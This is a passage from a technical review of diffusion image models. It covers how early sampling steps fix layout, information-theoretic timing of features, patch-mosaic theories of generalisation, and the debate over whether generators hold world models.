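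$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(a-b))\big), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

Here $a$ is the vector of 1,280 numbers that one attention block adds at one position, and $z$ has 5,120 entries. TopK keeps the 10 or 20 largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction that may represent a concept. Tinaz and colleagues trained separate autoencoders for the start, middle and end of a 50-step DDIM run. In the U-Net's bottleneck at the first step, the autoencoders recovered 56% to 63% of the variance, so they missed more than a third of it.

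To name the directions, the researchers generated images from 40,000 prompts and used other networks to outline the objects. A direction got an object's name if its active region overlapped the object with an intersection over union above 0.5. They could then predict the layout of a new image by marking the positions whose active directions had names close in meaning to a noun in the prompt.

On 5,000 new prompts, masks predicted from the bottleneck at the first step had an intersection over union of about 0.26 with the objects in the finished image. Accuracy rose and levelled off by the middle of the run, partly because the later predictions were often better than the labels. In one example, the first step already gave rough masks for men walking on dirt in front of palm trees, while the clean-image estimate showed nothing recognisable. This is a better comparison than that of Chen and colleagues,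 who looked only at the noisy code, but Tinaz and colleagues judged the estimate by eye.

A score of 0.26 is modest, since marking the whole picture scored about 0.2 on Tang, Liu and colleagues' images. The activations also contain information about the prompt, and palm trees usually stand in the upper part of a photograph, so some of the score may come from typical object positions. Comparing the score with that of a map of where each named object tends to appear would show how much of the 0.26 comes from this particular picture.

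Tinaz and colleagues tried to confine an object to one quarter of the image by adding the object's directions to the bottleneck activations inside that quarter and subtracting them elsewhere. They tested ten objects and used a segmentation network to find where each one ended up. In separate runs, they added a style direction, such as "cartoon", at every position. They counted the edit as a success if it raised the image's CLIP similarity to words associated with that direction.

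| When they intervened | Object in the chosen quarter | Style edit succeeded | Average rise in CLIP similarity | Visible change (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 40% of the run | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Next 40% | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Last 20% | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

The chance success rate on the object test is 25%. Edits could move objects early in the run but mostly not later. One mid-run attempt to move a large book turned a nearby teacup into a book instead. The style success rates look high partly because any rise counts as a success, and a random change might produce a rise about half the time. The size of the rise distinguishes the stages better. Early style edits rearranged the picture without giving it the style.

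However, the edits varied in strength. The setting for moving objects was 4,000 early, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end. Tinaz and colleagues found that early edits had to be very strong, probably because skip connections let information bypass the bottleneck. Mid-run edits already distorted the pictures at 400, so stronger ones might have ruined them before moving anything. The results are good evidence that objects become harder to move, but they don't show when moving them becomes impossible. Finding that point would require testing a range of strengths at every step.

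For a single picture in this set-up, the four meanings of "settled" give very different times. DDIM adds no fresh noise, so the starting noise and prompt determine the layout before the first step. The activations at that step already roughly predict the layout, although the estimate still shows nothing. A strong edit early in the run can still usually move an object.

### Measuring when information about a feature enters

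Pan and colleagues replaced judgments about individual pictures with a measure of how fast the noisy image gains information about a feature. Dividing the noisy image by $\sigma_t$ gives

$$x_\gamma = \sqrt{\gamma}\,x_0 + \varepsilon$$

where $\gamma$ is the SNR. Let $m_\varnothing(\gamma)$ be the lowest average squared error that any denoiser can reach on this input, and $m_Y(\gamma)$ the lowest for a denoiser that also knows a feature $Y$, such as the class. Knowing $Y$ can't hurt, so $m_Y \le m_\varnothing$.

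A known identity in information theory says that as $\gamma$ rises, the information in $x_\gamma$ about the clean image grows at the rate $\tfrac12 m_\varnothing$. For someone who already knows $Y$, it grows at the rate $\tfrac12 m_Y$. The noisy image depends on $Y$ only through the clean image, so the difference between these two amounts of information is exactly what the noisy image reveals about $Y$. Therefore

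$$\frac{d}{d\gamma}\, I(Y; x_\gamma) = \tfrac12\big[m_\varnothing(\gamma) - m_Y(\gamma)\big]$$

The rate per unit of $\log\gamma$ is this expression times $\gamma$. Suppose that at an SNR of 0.05, the total squared error over the image is 100 without the class and 96 with it. Information about the class then enters at $\tfrac12 \times 0.05 \times 4 = 0.1$ nats, or about 0.14 bits, per unit of log-SNR. In the two-point example, knowing which option is correct removes the whole error. The rate per unit of log-SNR peaks at about 1.5 times the SNR of the split, and the total information is exactly one bit.

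Features overlap, since a mask in the shape of a giraffe also reveals the class. Pan and colleagues therefore put the features in a chain and credit each one only with what it adds to those before it:

$$\frac{d}{d\log\gamma}\, I(Y_k; x_\gamma \mid Y_1,\dots,Y_{k-1}) = \frac{\gamma}{2}\big[m_{k-1}(\gamma) - m_k(\gamma)\big]$$

where $m_k$ is the lowest error for a denoiser that knows the first $k$ features. In practice, trained networks stand in for the ideal denoisers.

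Pan and colleagues found a coarse-to-fine order in small pixel models, but it became clear when they counted only what each frequency band added to the lower ones. When they measured each of the 17 bands in handwritten digits separately, the curves overlapped heavily.

For scene content, the chain of features was class, then object mask, then edges inside the mask. The researchers used 485 ImageNet classes for which a segmentation network could reliably find the named object. They fine-tuned existing generators for pixels and for three compressed codes to accept each added feature.

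In the pixel model, information about the mask entered earlier and more strongly than information about the class. So at least in this model, the noisy image reveals the object's location and shape before it reveals what the object is. The order of the chain makes this more convincing, because it counts any information that the class and mask share as information about the class.

A representation autoencoder (RAE), whose code consists of DINOv2 features, gave the opposite order. Class information peaked at a log-SNR of −3.75, the mask at −2.75 and edges at −1.75. If these are natural logarithms, as in the formula, the SNRs are about 0.02, 0.06 and 0.17. Class also came before mask in VAVAE, whose code is trained to align with features from a vision network, but the mask and edge curves overlapped. Stable Diffusion's standard autoencoder didn't produce the strict order either. DINOv2 features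 differ a lot between classes, which may be why class information peaks at a higher noise level. Whether identity or layout comes first therefore depends on the representation the model adds noise to, not just on the picture.

The RAE result held in two checks. Putting the mask before the class in the chain moved the peaks to −4.00 for class and −3.25 for mask, which narrowed the gap but kept the order. A model about a sixth of the size reached the same peaks after 60 passes through the training data. The evidence for the pixel result is weaker. The average error in pixel space fell only from 0.0540 with the class to 0.0518 with the mask added and 0.0516 with edges, and Pan and colleagues report the reversed chain only for the RAE. Each measurement comes from a single training run. Pan and colleagues also found that starting from pretrained weights and training from scratch could lead to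 different conclusions, which is a serious problem for a method that depends on small differences between nearly ideal denoisers.

The method comes closest to the test of redrawing later noise. If a perfect model generates with fresh noise, its noisy images have the same distribution as real photographs with noise added, so whatever can't be determined about a feature from those photographs is still undecided in the model's images. But the curves average over many images, and a peak marks only the fastest gain, so much may remain undecided after it.

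The four representations also differed in how quickly a generator learned them. In a matched test without class labels, the best FID was 78.5 for pixels, 30.8 for Stable Diffusion's code, 21.2 for VAVAE and 8.4 for the RAE. The representation with the cleanest ordering was also learned fastest, though Pan and colleagues don't claim that one caused the other.

### Timings in recent text-to-image models

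Yu and Lu (2026), in *CAST*, needed to know when layout forms to choose which steps to adjust during fine-tuning. They decoded the clean-image estimate at every step and measured its CLIP similarity to the prompt. The similarity rose steeply, then levelled off after 11% of the run in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 14% in Qwen-Image-2512 and 21% in FLUX.2-dev. The decoded estimates already showed the main layout by then.

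This measures when the estimate becomes recognisable as what the prompt asked for, which isn't quite when its layout becomes final. An object could still shift sideways without changing the similarity much. Yu and Lu also placed the bend at the point of greatest curvature, which moves if one rescales the similarity axis. The percentages are useful rough values, but the difference between 11% and 14% may mean nothing.

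They also examined activations in FLUX.2-dev, using 10 difficult prompts with 64 images each. For each fact in a prompt, they compared the average activations of images that got it right with those of images that got it wrong. For spatial relations, the two groups separated most clearly at step 3 of 50, the earliest step recorded. For counts, they did so at step 7, and for attributes such as colour or material, from step 7 onwards. Spatial arrangement therefore seems to become readable from the activations before number and appearance, at least on prompts that the model often fails.

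Yiflach and colleagues found a similar concentration in the early steps when they steered objects into requested positions in Stable Diffusion 2.1. Limiting repeated adjustments to the first 10% of steps, with single adjustments afterwards, lowered accuracy from 65% to 60% and cut the time per image from 90 to 25 seconds. Extending the repeated adjustments to the first 20% restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. Early steps matter most for position, but this doesn't show that position is settled after the first 20%, because the single adjustments continued.

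Final quality is also predictable early. *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* describes small networks that use activations from partway through a run to predict the finished picture's scores on automatic quality metrics. The table gives rank correlations between the predicted and actual scores, where 1 means that both put the pictures in the same order. ImageReward is a model trained on human preferences.

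| Model and score | After 10% | After 20% | After 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2, ImageReward | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion 2, aesthetic score | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| FLUX.1-dev, ImageReward | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| FLUX.1-dev, aesthetic score | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The researchers trained the networks only on activations from 20% to 60% of the run. The networks may therefore do badly at 10% just because they never saw such noisy activations, rather than because quality gets settled between 10% and 20%. Some prompts are also harder than others, which could inflate the correlations.

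However, the predictions can distinguish between images made from the same prompt. Running five starting noises for 20% of the steps and finishing only the most promising one takes $0.2 + 0.8/5 = 0.36$ of the computation needed to finish all five. With Stable Diffusion 2, this raised the average ImageReward score from 0.49 to 1.59.

### How much the starting noise decides

With the random sampler of Ho and colleagues, the noise added during sampling determines the image, and the starting noise has almost no effect. A fully noised image keeps only about 0.00001 bits of information about the original per color value, or 0.03 bits for a whole CIFAR-10 picture.

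With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise determines everything that the prompt leaves open. In Wang and Vastola's Gaussian model, the sampler amplifies broad patterns most, so noise that is slightly brighter on the left can become a picture that is much brighter on the left. Real models are more complicated, but this amplification explains how noise that looks featureless can determine a layout.

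Yiflach and colleagues tested this influence in FLUX.1-schnell, a version of FLUX that needs only a few steps. They used their attention-map classifier to adjust only the starting noise, and accuracy on relative positions rose from 26% to 52%. The starting noise can therefore determine which object goes where. But optimised noise may contain patterns that are rare in random noise, so the result doesn't measure how much ordinary noise affects layout.

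The starting noise does not determine the layout by itself, as Hertz and colleagues showed by changing single words in prompts. One could measure how much the prompt and the noise each contribute by generating images from every combination of many prompts and many starting noises, then comparing object positions.

### What a percentage of steps means

The noise level after 20% of the steps can be very different under different schedules. The table shows when a run with evenly spaced steps passes Choi and colleagues' two boundaries under each schedule. The last row replaces each time $t$ with $3t/(1+2t)$, a common adjustment that makes the sampler spend more of its steps at high noise.

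| Schedule | SNR passes 0.01 | SNR passes 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 33% | 74% |
| Cosine | 6% | 50% |
| Flow matching | 9% | 50% |
| Flow matching, shifted | 23% | 75% |

The coarse stage ends after 6% of one run and 33% of another, although the noise level is the same at both points. Conversely, 11% of the way through a run, the SNR is about 0.015 with plain flow matching and 0.0017 with the shifted version. Yu and Lu's three percentages could therefore differ because the models use different schedules.

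Even a measured peak can move with the choice of axis. Pan and colleagues' curves show information per unit of log-SNR. Converting them to information per step may move the peak, because it multiplies each point by how fast the log-SNR changes there.

Reporting the SNR removes the effect of the schedule, but it doesn't make all models comparable. A large picture remains recognisable at an SNR that would hide a small one, because a broad shape covers more pixels and the noise averages out over them. Compressed codes differ in the same way. At an SNR of 0.02, the class can still be readable in a DINOv2 code, which has 768 numbers at each position, but may not be readable in pixels.

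## Composing new images from local patches

A model that settles the layout and then the details has to learn both from its training images, and the mathematics of denoising suggests that it should only be able to copy those images. For a finite training set $x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(n)}$, the best possible denoiser has an exact formula:

$$m_t(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(x)\,x^{(i)}, \qquad w_i(x) = \frac{\exp\!\left(-\lVert x-\alpha_t x^{(i)}\rVert^2/2\sigma_t^2\right)}{\sum_{j}\exp\!\left(-\lVert x-\alpha_t x^{(j)}\rVert^2/2\sigma_t^2\right)}$$

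This is the average of compatible clean images, with the training images as the only candidates. As the noise falls, one candidate gets nearly all the weight. Suppose two training images differ by 10 in their squared distance from the noisy image. The nearer one gets 148 times the weight of the other at $\sigma_t=1$, and about 485 million times at $\sigma_t=0.5$. A sampler that follows this formula therefore ends on a training image, the collapse that Biroli and colleagues studied.

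Trained models usually produce new images, so the novelty must come from how they differ from this perfect denoiser. Their errors can't be random, because random errors would produce garbage instead of the plausible pictures that real networks produce.

Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, compared the perfect denoiser with four networks trained on CIFAR-10, including U-Nets and transformers. On noised training images, the networks closely matched the perfect denoiser at very high and very low noise, but not at signal-to-noise ratios between about 0.01 and 11. In that range, all the architectures made similar errors.

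The match at low noise is not very surprising, because the right answer for a lightly noised training image is that image. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, added light noise to images from outside the training set. The perfect denoiser replaced each image with the nearest training image, while a trained network kept most of the input image's coarse structure.

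### Guessing from a patch

In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) attribute the useful errors to two properties of convolutional networks, locality and translation equivariance. Locality means that the denoised value at a pixel depends only on a surrounding patch of the noisy image. Translation equivariance means that the network applies the same rule at every position, so shifting the input shifts the output.

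They worked out the best denoiser that obeys each restriction. With equivariance alone, it can produce only shifted copies of training images. With locality alone, each pixel makes its own guess about which training image it came from, using only its patch, so distant pixels can settle on different images. With both restrictions, a pixel doesn't know its position either, and its patch can match a training patch from anywhere. If $\Omega_q$ is the patch around pixel $q$, the best estimate for that pixel is

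$$m_t(x)_q = \sum_{\varphi} w_\varphi\,\varphi_{\text{centre}}, \qquad w_\varphi \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_{\Omega_q}-\alpha_t\varphi\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\right)$$

where the sum covers every patch $\varphi$ of that size in the training set. This is the perfect denoiser's formula again, with patches in place of whole images. As before, the closest candidate takes over as the noise falls, but each pixel now has its own closest candidate. Kamb and Ganguli proved that if generation converges, every pixel ends up equal to the centre of the training patch most similar to its surroundings. They call the result a locally consistent patch mosaic.

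The simplest example has two training images, one all black (−1) and one all white (+1), and uses 3×3 patches. If the noisy values in a pixel's patch add up to $S$, the formula estimates that pixel's value as $\tanh(\alpha_t S/\sigma_t^2)$. For the perfect denoiser, $S$ is the sum over the whole picture, so all pixels turn the same colour. With patches, each pixel has its own sum, and the finished picture only has to give each pixel the majority colour of its 3×3 patch.

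A lone white pixel on black breaks this rule because eight of the nine pixels in its patch are black. A 4×4 white square also breaks it, because the patch around each corner pixel has four white pixels and five black ones. The square satisfies the rule if its four corner pixels are removed. Vertical stripes also satisfy it if each is at least two pixels wide. In an image 32 pixels wide whose edges wrap around, two training images allow about 4.9 million patterns of these stripes alone.

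Real convolutional networks usually pad the image with zeros instead of wrapping around its edges, and the padding provides rough information about the position of pixels near the edge. Kamb and Ganguli therefore let edge patches match only training patches at the same distance from the edge. When they instead trained a network with wrap-around edges on handwritten digits, its images looked more like textures and less like digits.

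Restricting the denoiser to patches visibly degrades the generated images. In *Sampling, Diffusions, and Stochastic Localization* (2023), the denoiser was a two-layer convolutional network in which each output pixel depended on a 9×9 patch, and the generated images had only short-range correlations.

### Predicting individual pictures

The theory doesn't specify the patch size, so Kamb and Ganguli chose it by comparing a trained network's output at each step with the formula's output for a range of sizes. The best-matching size was large in early steps and shrank to 3×3 in the last few. One fitted number per step is far too little to encode what any particular picture will show.

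They then gave the formula and the network the same starting noise and compared the finished pictures. The table gives the median $r^2$ (1 is a perfect match) over 100 pictures. The networks had no self-attention except in the last row.

| Network and dataset | Patches from anywhere | Patches from the same position | Perfect denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, digits (MNIST) | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
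| ResNet, clothes (FashionMNIST) | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| ResNet, faces (CelebA) | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| U-Net, digits | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| U-Net, clothes | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| U-Net, CIFAR-10 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| U-Net, faces | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| U-Net with self-attention, CIFAR-10 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.48 |

These predictions are very good for a formula with no training. Their accuracy depends somewhat on the sampler. Running the CIFAR-10 U-Net for 20 steps instead of 150 lowers its match with the formula from 0.90 to 0.82, and Kamb and Ganguli have no explanation for the drop.

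Patches from the same position did better only for the U-Net trained on faces. Its layers can combine information from the whole 32×32 picture, including the edges, so it can determine each pixel's position. This helps with faces, where eyes and mouths are always in similar places. The ResNet can use at most 17×17 pixels at once and produced less structured faces.

For a network with self-attention, the fit drops to 0.77. Some of that network's pictures were incoherent and closely matched the mosaic, while others were coherent but barely resembled it. In the largest group of pictures, the network seemed to form a recognisable object from the mosaic, often by smoothing the background and making the foreground stand out. Kamb and Ganguli reused the patch sizes they had fitted to the ResNet, so sizes fitted to this network might have given a somewhat better match.

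The theory also reproduces the networks' mistakes. Networks trained on pictures of clothes sometimes drew trousers with three legs, tops with three arms or shoes with two toes, and the formula often produced the same faulty garment from the same noise. In roughly the last third of generation, the patches are less than about five pixels wide. Regions further apart than that develop independently, so each can become a sleeve regardless of how many sleeves the garment already has. According to Quanta Magazine, the extra fingers in early AI images had reminded Kamb of errors in biological development, where a body also forms from the bottom up. The explanation is convincing for these small networks, but it may not account for extra fingers in large models with attention, where distant positions can exchange information at every step.

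### Does locality come from the network or the data?

Kamb and Ganguli attribute locality to convolutions, but transformers also generate new images, even though they let every position attend to every other. Niedoba and colleagues tested both transformers and U-Nets and found that they made the same kinds of errors. They also measured how much an output pixel in a U-Net responds to each input pixel. Half of the total response came from a 13×13 patch at very high noise and from a 3×3 patch at very low noise.

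They built a patch-based denoiser, which estimates many overlapping patches separately and averages the results. It compares each patch only with training patches from the same position, unlike the full version of Kamb and Ganguli's theory. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026) later included it in a more general family of such formulas. The patch-based denoiser's CIFAR-10 samples had a similarity score of 0.55 with those of trained networks, compared with 0.34 for the perfect denoiser, as measured by a network that detects copied images. Its samples had roughly the right content, but small errors in the middle of generation built up and caused visible artifacts.

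Lukoianov and colleagues argue that locality comes from correlations between pixels in the training images. Their starting point is the best denoiser that can only weight and add pixels, known as the Wiener filter. With an image weight of 1, it is

$$W_t = U\,\mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\sigma_t^2}\right)U^{\top}$$

where the columns of $U$ are the directions in which the training images vary and $\lambda_i$ is the variance along each. Row $q$ of this matrix gives the weight of every input pixel in the estimate for pixel $q$.

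If two neighbouring pixels each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, then at a noise variance of 1 the filter estimates the first pixel by giving it a weight of 0.37 and its neighbour 0.28. At a noise variance of 0.01, the weights are 0.95 and 0.04. Neighbours improve the estimate less as the noise falls, so the useful region shrinks as generation proceeds. If the two pixels were uncorrelated, the neighbour would get no weight at any noise level. In photographs, nearby pixels are strongly correlated and distant ones much less so, which produces compact patches without convolutions.

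To separate the two explanations, Lukoianov and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and changed the data. They added a faint letter W to every CIFAR-10 image, always in the same place but in a random colour, and trained a new U-Net. This made all the pixels in the W vary together, even those far apart. Once the noise was low enough for the pattern to stand out, the region that affected the output took on the shape of a W, whereas it should have stayed compact if convolutions determined its shape. When they instead kept the data fixed and changed the architecture, a U-Net and a diffusion transformer trained on CIFAR-10 responded to similar regions. In a model trained on centred faces, the regions were irregular, varied with the output pixel's position, and followed correlations such as the one between the two eyes.

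This is strong evidence that the data shapes the patches when the architecture allows it. The architecture still sets limits, since Kamb and Ganguli's ResNet couldn't have learned a W wider than 17 pixels. Correlations also don't explain why networks fail to memorise. The perfect denoiser for the same images responds to every pixel, so something about the network or its training must keep it close to a smoother solution. Lukoianov and colleagues point out that at low noise, training covers only small regions around the training images, so the loss barely constrains the network elsewhere.

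They used the Wiener filter to decide which pixels each output pixel should depend on, then averaged training images as in the patch theory, so they didn't need to measure patch sizes on a trained network. The table gives the average $r^2$ between each method's images and those of a trained U-Net without self-attention.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Faces (CelebA-HQ) | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect denoiser | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
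| Wiener filter alone | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Kamb and Ganguli | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Niedoba and colleagues | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Lukoianov and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Same U-Net, trained again | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Kamb and Ganguli's formula does far worse here than in their own tests. Their networks had no normalisation layers, which can carry information across the whole picture, and the two studies used different numbers of sampling steps. The studies also seem to define $r^2$ differently, since a squared correlation can't be negative. The scores in the two tables therefore aren't comparable.

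The last row provides a benchmark for the formulas. On digits, two trainings of the same network agree almost perfectly, while the best formula explains only about half of the variation. The measure can also be misleading. The Wiener filter, a linear filter that compares no patches, still scores 0.82 on faces, presumably because broad areas of colour account for most of the variation between pixels.

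### When local denoising fails

If a patch is enough at some noise levels but not at others, there should be a point at which local denoising breaks down. *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* (2025) studied such a breakdown as a kind of phase transition. Divide a noisy picture into a small region $A$, a ring $B$ around it and everything else, $C$. Local denoising works if $C$ reveals almost nothing about $A$ to someone who already knows $B$. This remaining information typically falls off with the distance between $A$ and $C$:

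$$I(A;C \mid B) \approx I_0\, e^{-d_{AC}/\xi}$$

When the length $\xi$ approaches the size of the picture, no small ring is enough. This is the nonlocality transition.

In *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the nonlocality transition coincides with symmetry breaking, the point at which a run commits to one of several alternatives. There is good reason to expect this, because a golden retriever and a golden cat can have similar fur, so telling them apart requires looking at the whole animal.

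Zhang and colleagues studied DiT-XL, which generates images of ImageNet classes, and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. They made a local version of each model by letting image tokens attend only to tokens within a chosen radius, while the class or prompt still reached every token. At each time $t$, where $t=1$ is pure noise, they measured how much the model's output changed when they restricted attention this way, and how much it changed when they removed the class or prompt. Both changes were largest around $t=0.2$ in DiT-XL and close to $t=1$ in Stable Diffusion 3.

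They also repeated Sclocchi and colleagues' forward-backward experiments on both models. In DiT-XL, the class began to change abruptly at a noise level of about $t=0.5$, and the thresholds at which local versions failed approached this level as the radius grew. The average pixel error rose smoothly. In Stable Diffusion 3, the threshold was again close to pure noise.

Another experiment allowed full attention only during one window of generation. In DiT-XL, full attention helped most when this window was centred near $t=0.4$, close to the time when briefly supplying the class also helped most. When attention was local throughout, the model responded to a request for a golden retriever with many small dogs that merged into one another, each about as large as the attention radius. This looks like Kamb and Ganguli's mosaic, but with whole animals as the pieces.

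The two transitions coincide within each kind of test, but for DiT-XL their timing differs between tests. On its noise schedule, $t=0.2$ and $t=0.5$ correspond to signal-to-noise ratios of about 1.9 and 0.09. Zhang and colleagues suggest that DiT-XL keeps using distant context and the class after they stop being necessary, which is possible but untested. Restricting attention also puts a model in a state that did not occur in training, so some of the damage may come from the disruption itself. The restriction is also incomplete, because information can still travel from neighbour to neighbour through successive layers.

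### Mosaics and scene structure

Kamb and Ganguli's formula compares pixel colours and has no terms for depth, objects or surfaces. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026), a philosophical reading of machine learning, infers from such faulty garments that diffusion models have no grasp of wholes, and holds that attention doesn't replace the mosaic. This argument relies too heavily on one network with attention, trained on 32×32 images. The coherent objects in that network's images may lie largely in the part that the mosaic doesn't predict.

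The patch theory also describes only what a network computes, not how. For CIFAR-10, the formula compares each pixel's patch with up to 51 million training patches at every step. A network with far fewer weights than that has to summarise the patches, and the summary could include edges, object parts or even depth. A successful depth probe therefore doesn't contradict the theory. The interventions of Chen and colleagues are harder to reconcile with it, because they moved the main object, and small patches alone cannot determine where a whole object goes.

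The two could be reconciled if patches are large early and small late. Early patches could cover most of the scene and set its layout, while late ones fill in texture. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that late edits couldn't effectively move the object. But with a patch as large as the picture, the theory reduces to the perfect denoiser, which can only blend the layouts of its training images. If a prompt describes an arrangement that no training image shows, the model has to recombine whole objects, and the patch theory doesn't explain how.

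Zhang and colleagues' results also complicate the idea that long-range information matters most at the start. In DiT-XL, local attention came close to full attention at very high and very low noise, but failed at the levels in between. Niedoba and colleagues had found a similar pattern with their formulas on CIFAR-10. Near pure noise, the clean-image estimate is close to an overall average whatever the input, so patch size hardly matters. The maps that show wide patches in the earliest steps record where a pixel's response is spread, but not how much it affects the estimate.

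The evidence for shrinking patches comes mostly from small images. Kamb and Ganguli used images of at most 32×32 pixels, and Niedoba and colleagues and Lukoianov and colleagues used images of at most 64×64. Lukoianov and colleagues leave complex architectures and conditional generation to future work. Zhang and colleagues' experiments go furthest beyond these limits, with 256×256 images for DiT-XL and 512×512 images for Stable Diffusion 3. In DiT-XL, using full attention between $t=0.7$ and $t=0.2$ and local attention before and after kept a dog more coherent than the reverse arrangement did. This supports the idea that late steps can be mostly local, but it doesn't show that a mosaic of training patches would predict the image. A more direct test would restrict attention in Stable Diffusion one window of steps at a time and check whether the depth probe and the layout fail in the same windows.

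## Whether scene structure amounts to a world model

A network that builds pictures out of patches could still use an internal description of the scene to choose them. Some researchers call such a description a world model and others think the term is far too strong, but they often mean different things by it.

### What the two sides claim

Chen and colleagues presented their depth and salient-object results as further evidence that neural networks "learn to create world models in the context of image synthesis". They used "world models" in a modest sense, to mean simple representations of scene geometry that affect the finished picture.

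OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) concluded that scaling up video generation models was a promising path towards general-purpose simulators of the physical world. Its evidence was a selection of videos from OpenAI's model Sora, without scores. In these videos, people and objects moved consistently through space as the camera turned, and objects often persisted while out of sight. The report also listed failures, such as glass that doesn't shatter properly and objects that appear from nowhere.

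*A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) traces the term "world model" through cognitive science and control theory to systems in which an agent practises inside a learned model before acting for real. A still-image generator has no actions and no passage of time, so it can't be a world model of that kind. *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also uses a demanding definition: a physical world model is an engine that simulates real-world dynamics according to physical laws.

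Sceptics think that correlated cues and local rules are enough to explain the pictures. In photographs, nearer ground is lower in the frame, distant things look smaller, and shadows usually touch the objects that cast them. A generator that had learned thousands of such regularities could draw convincing rooms without representing any room as a whole. Patch mosaics show that local rules alone can produce new and fairly plausible small images. The survey *World Models* (2026) similarly judges that video models capture regularities that correlate with physics, but don't enforce physical laws.

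A large set of cues that agree with one another is arguably close to a description of the scene, though a sceptic can answer that the cues agree only in familiar cases.

At least four separate claims about a generator are in dispute:

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Its activations describe the scene | A simple probe recovers scene properties better than image cues or the clean-image estimate allow | The probe does no better than those baselines |
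| It uses the description | Editing the description changes the picture as predicted | The picture stays the same or changes in some other way |
| The description is consistent across views and unfamiliar scenes | One readout works for new cameras and objects, and the pictures obey perspective | Readouts fail on new scenes, and lines or shadows in one picture disagree |
| It predicts the effects of a change | Shading, shadows and motion respond correctly, even in cases unlike the training data | Predictions drift towards the nearest familiar case |

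A generator can satisfy one of these without the others. For example, PixArt-α encodes viewing direction in a form that extends to new camera positions, at least for simple spheres, but Ding couldn't turn the camera by editing that encoding.

### The comparison with Othello

Othello-GPT is the best-known evidence that a network can build and use a description of something it never observes. It is a transformer trained on lists of Othello moves, without the rules or any picture of the board. Researchers could read the contents of the board from its activations, and when they edited those activations to change a square, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the new board. Chen and colleagues took the same two steps with images, first probing activations and then editing them.

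Othello is a clearer test for a world model than image generation is, because the board has a definite true state that determines which moves are legal. A generated picture of a room has no true depth, only another network's estimate of it, and many different pictures fit the same depth map. Much of the evidence about depth is also visible in the picture itself, whereas a list of moves never shows the board directly.

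Even when the true state is known, a probe's result depends on how the researcher describes that state. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, note that probes of Othello models give different results depending on whether the board labels are fixed or change with whose turn it is. Likewise, a depth probe could fail because the network stores the scene in terms the researcher didn't try.

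The edits that moved the main object are the closest parallel in image generation to the work on Othello-GPT. They support the claim that Stable Diffusion uses a description of where things are. But that description may be little more than an outline and a rough depth map, while the one in Othello-GPT covers every square of the board.

### Do generated pictures obey perspective?

If a generator worked from one consistent scene, parallel edges in its pictures should converge at a single vanishing point, and shadows from one lamp should agree. Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023) looked for violations of these rules in *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!* They captioned real photographs, used several generators to make pictures from the captions, and trained three classifiers to tell the generated pictures from the real ones. Each classifier received only geometric information extracted from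 the pictures, not the pictures themselves. One got line segments, another got the outlines of objects and their shadows, and the third got a perspective field, which records how each point is oriented relative to the horizon and the vanishing points.

Ordinary classifiers can often recognise generated pictures by their texture, so Sarkar and colleagues also trained one of these and selected the pictures on which it did no better than guessing. On those pictures, the best geometric classifier had an AUC of 0.82 for indoor scenes (using lines) and 0.84 for outdoor scenes (using perspective fields), where 0.5 is guessing. Across all the test sets, the scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.97. The training pictures came from Kandinsky 3, but the classifiers also worked on pictures from Stable Diffusion XL, PixArt-α, DALL-E 3 and Adobe Firefly.

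Sarkar and colleagues conclude that generators can't reliably reproduce the geometry of real images. But a classifier can separate two sets of pictures even if neither contains a mistake. Many of the real outdoor photographs came from a driving dataset, shot from inside cars. If a generator drew the same streets from a pedestrian's height, a classifier could identify its pictures even though their perspective was correct. The classifiers still worked on 1,000 recent photographs from social media and other websites, which makes this explanation less likely. The paper also shows pictures with real errors, such as two chairs whose shadows imply different lamps, but it doesn't count how often such errors occur.

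No one seems to have repeated this work directly on current generators. A related experiment shows how well a classifier can tell generators apart by their habits of composition alone. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models*, gave the same prompts to four leading open models, FLUX.2-dev, Qwen-Image-2512, HunyuanImage-3.0 and HiDream-O1-Dev. A classifier that received only an estimated depth map identified the right model 87.7% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With only the silhouettes of objects, accuracy was 59.5%. The models differed in their typical depth range, focal length and object shape, and Qwen-Image drew noticeably larger objects than the rest, but none of these differences is a geometric error.

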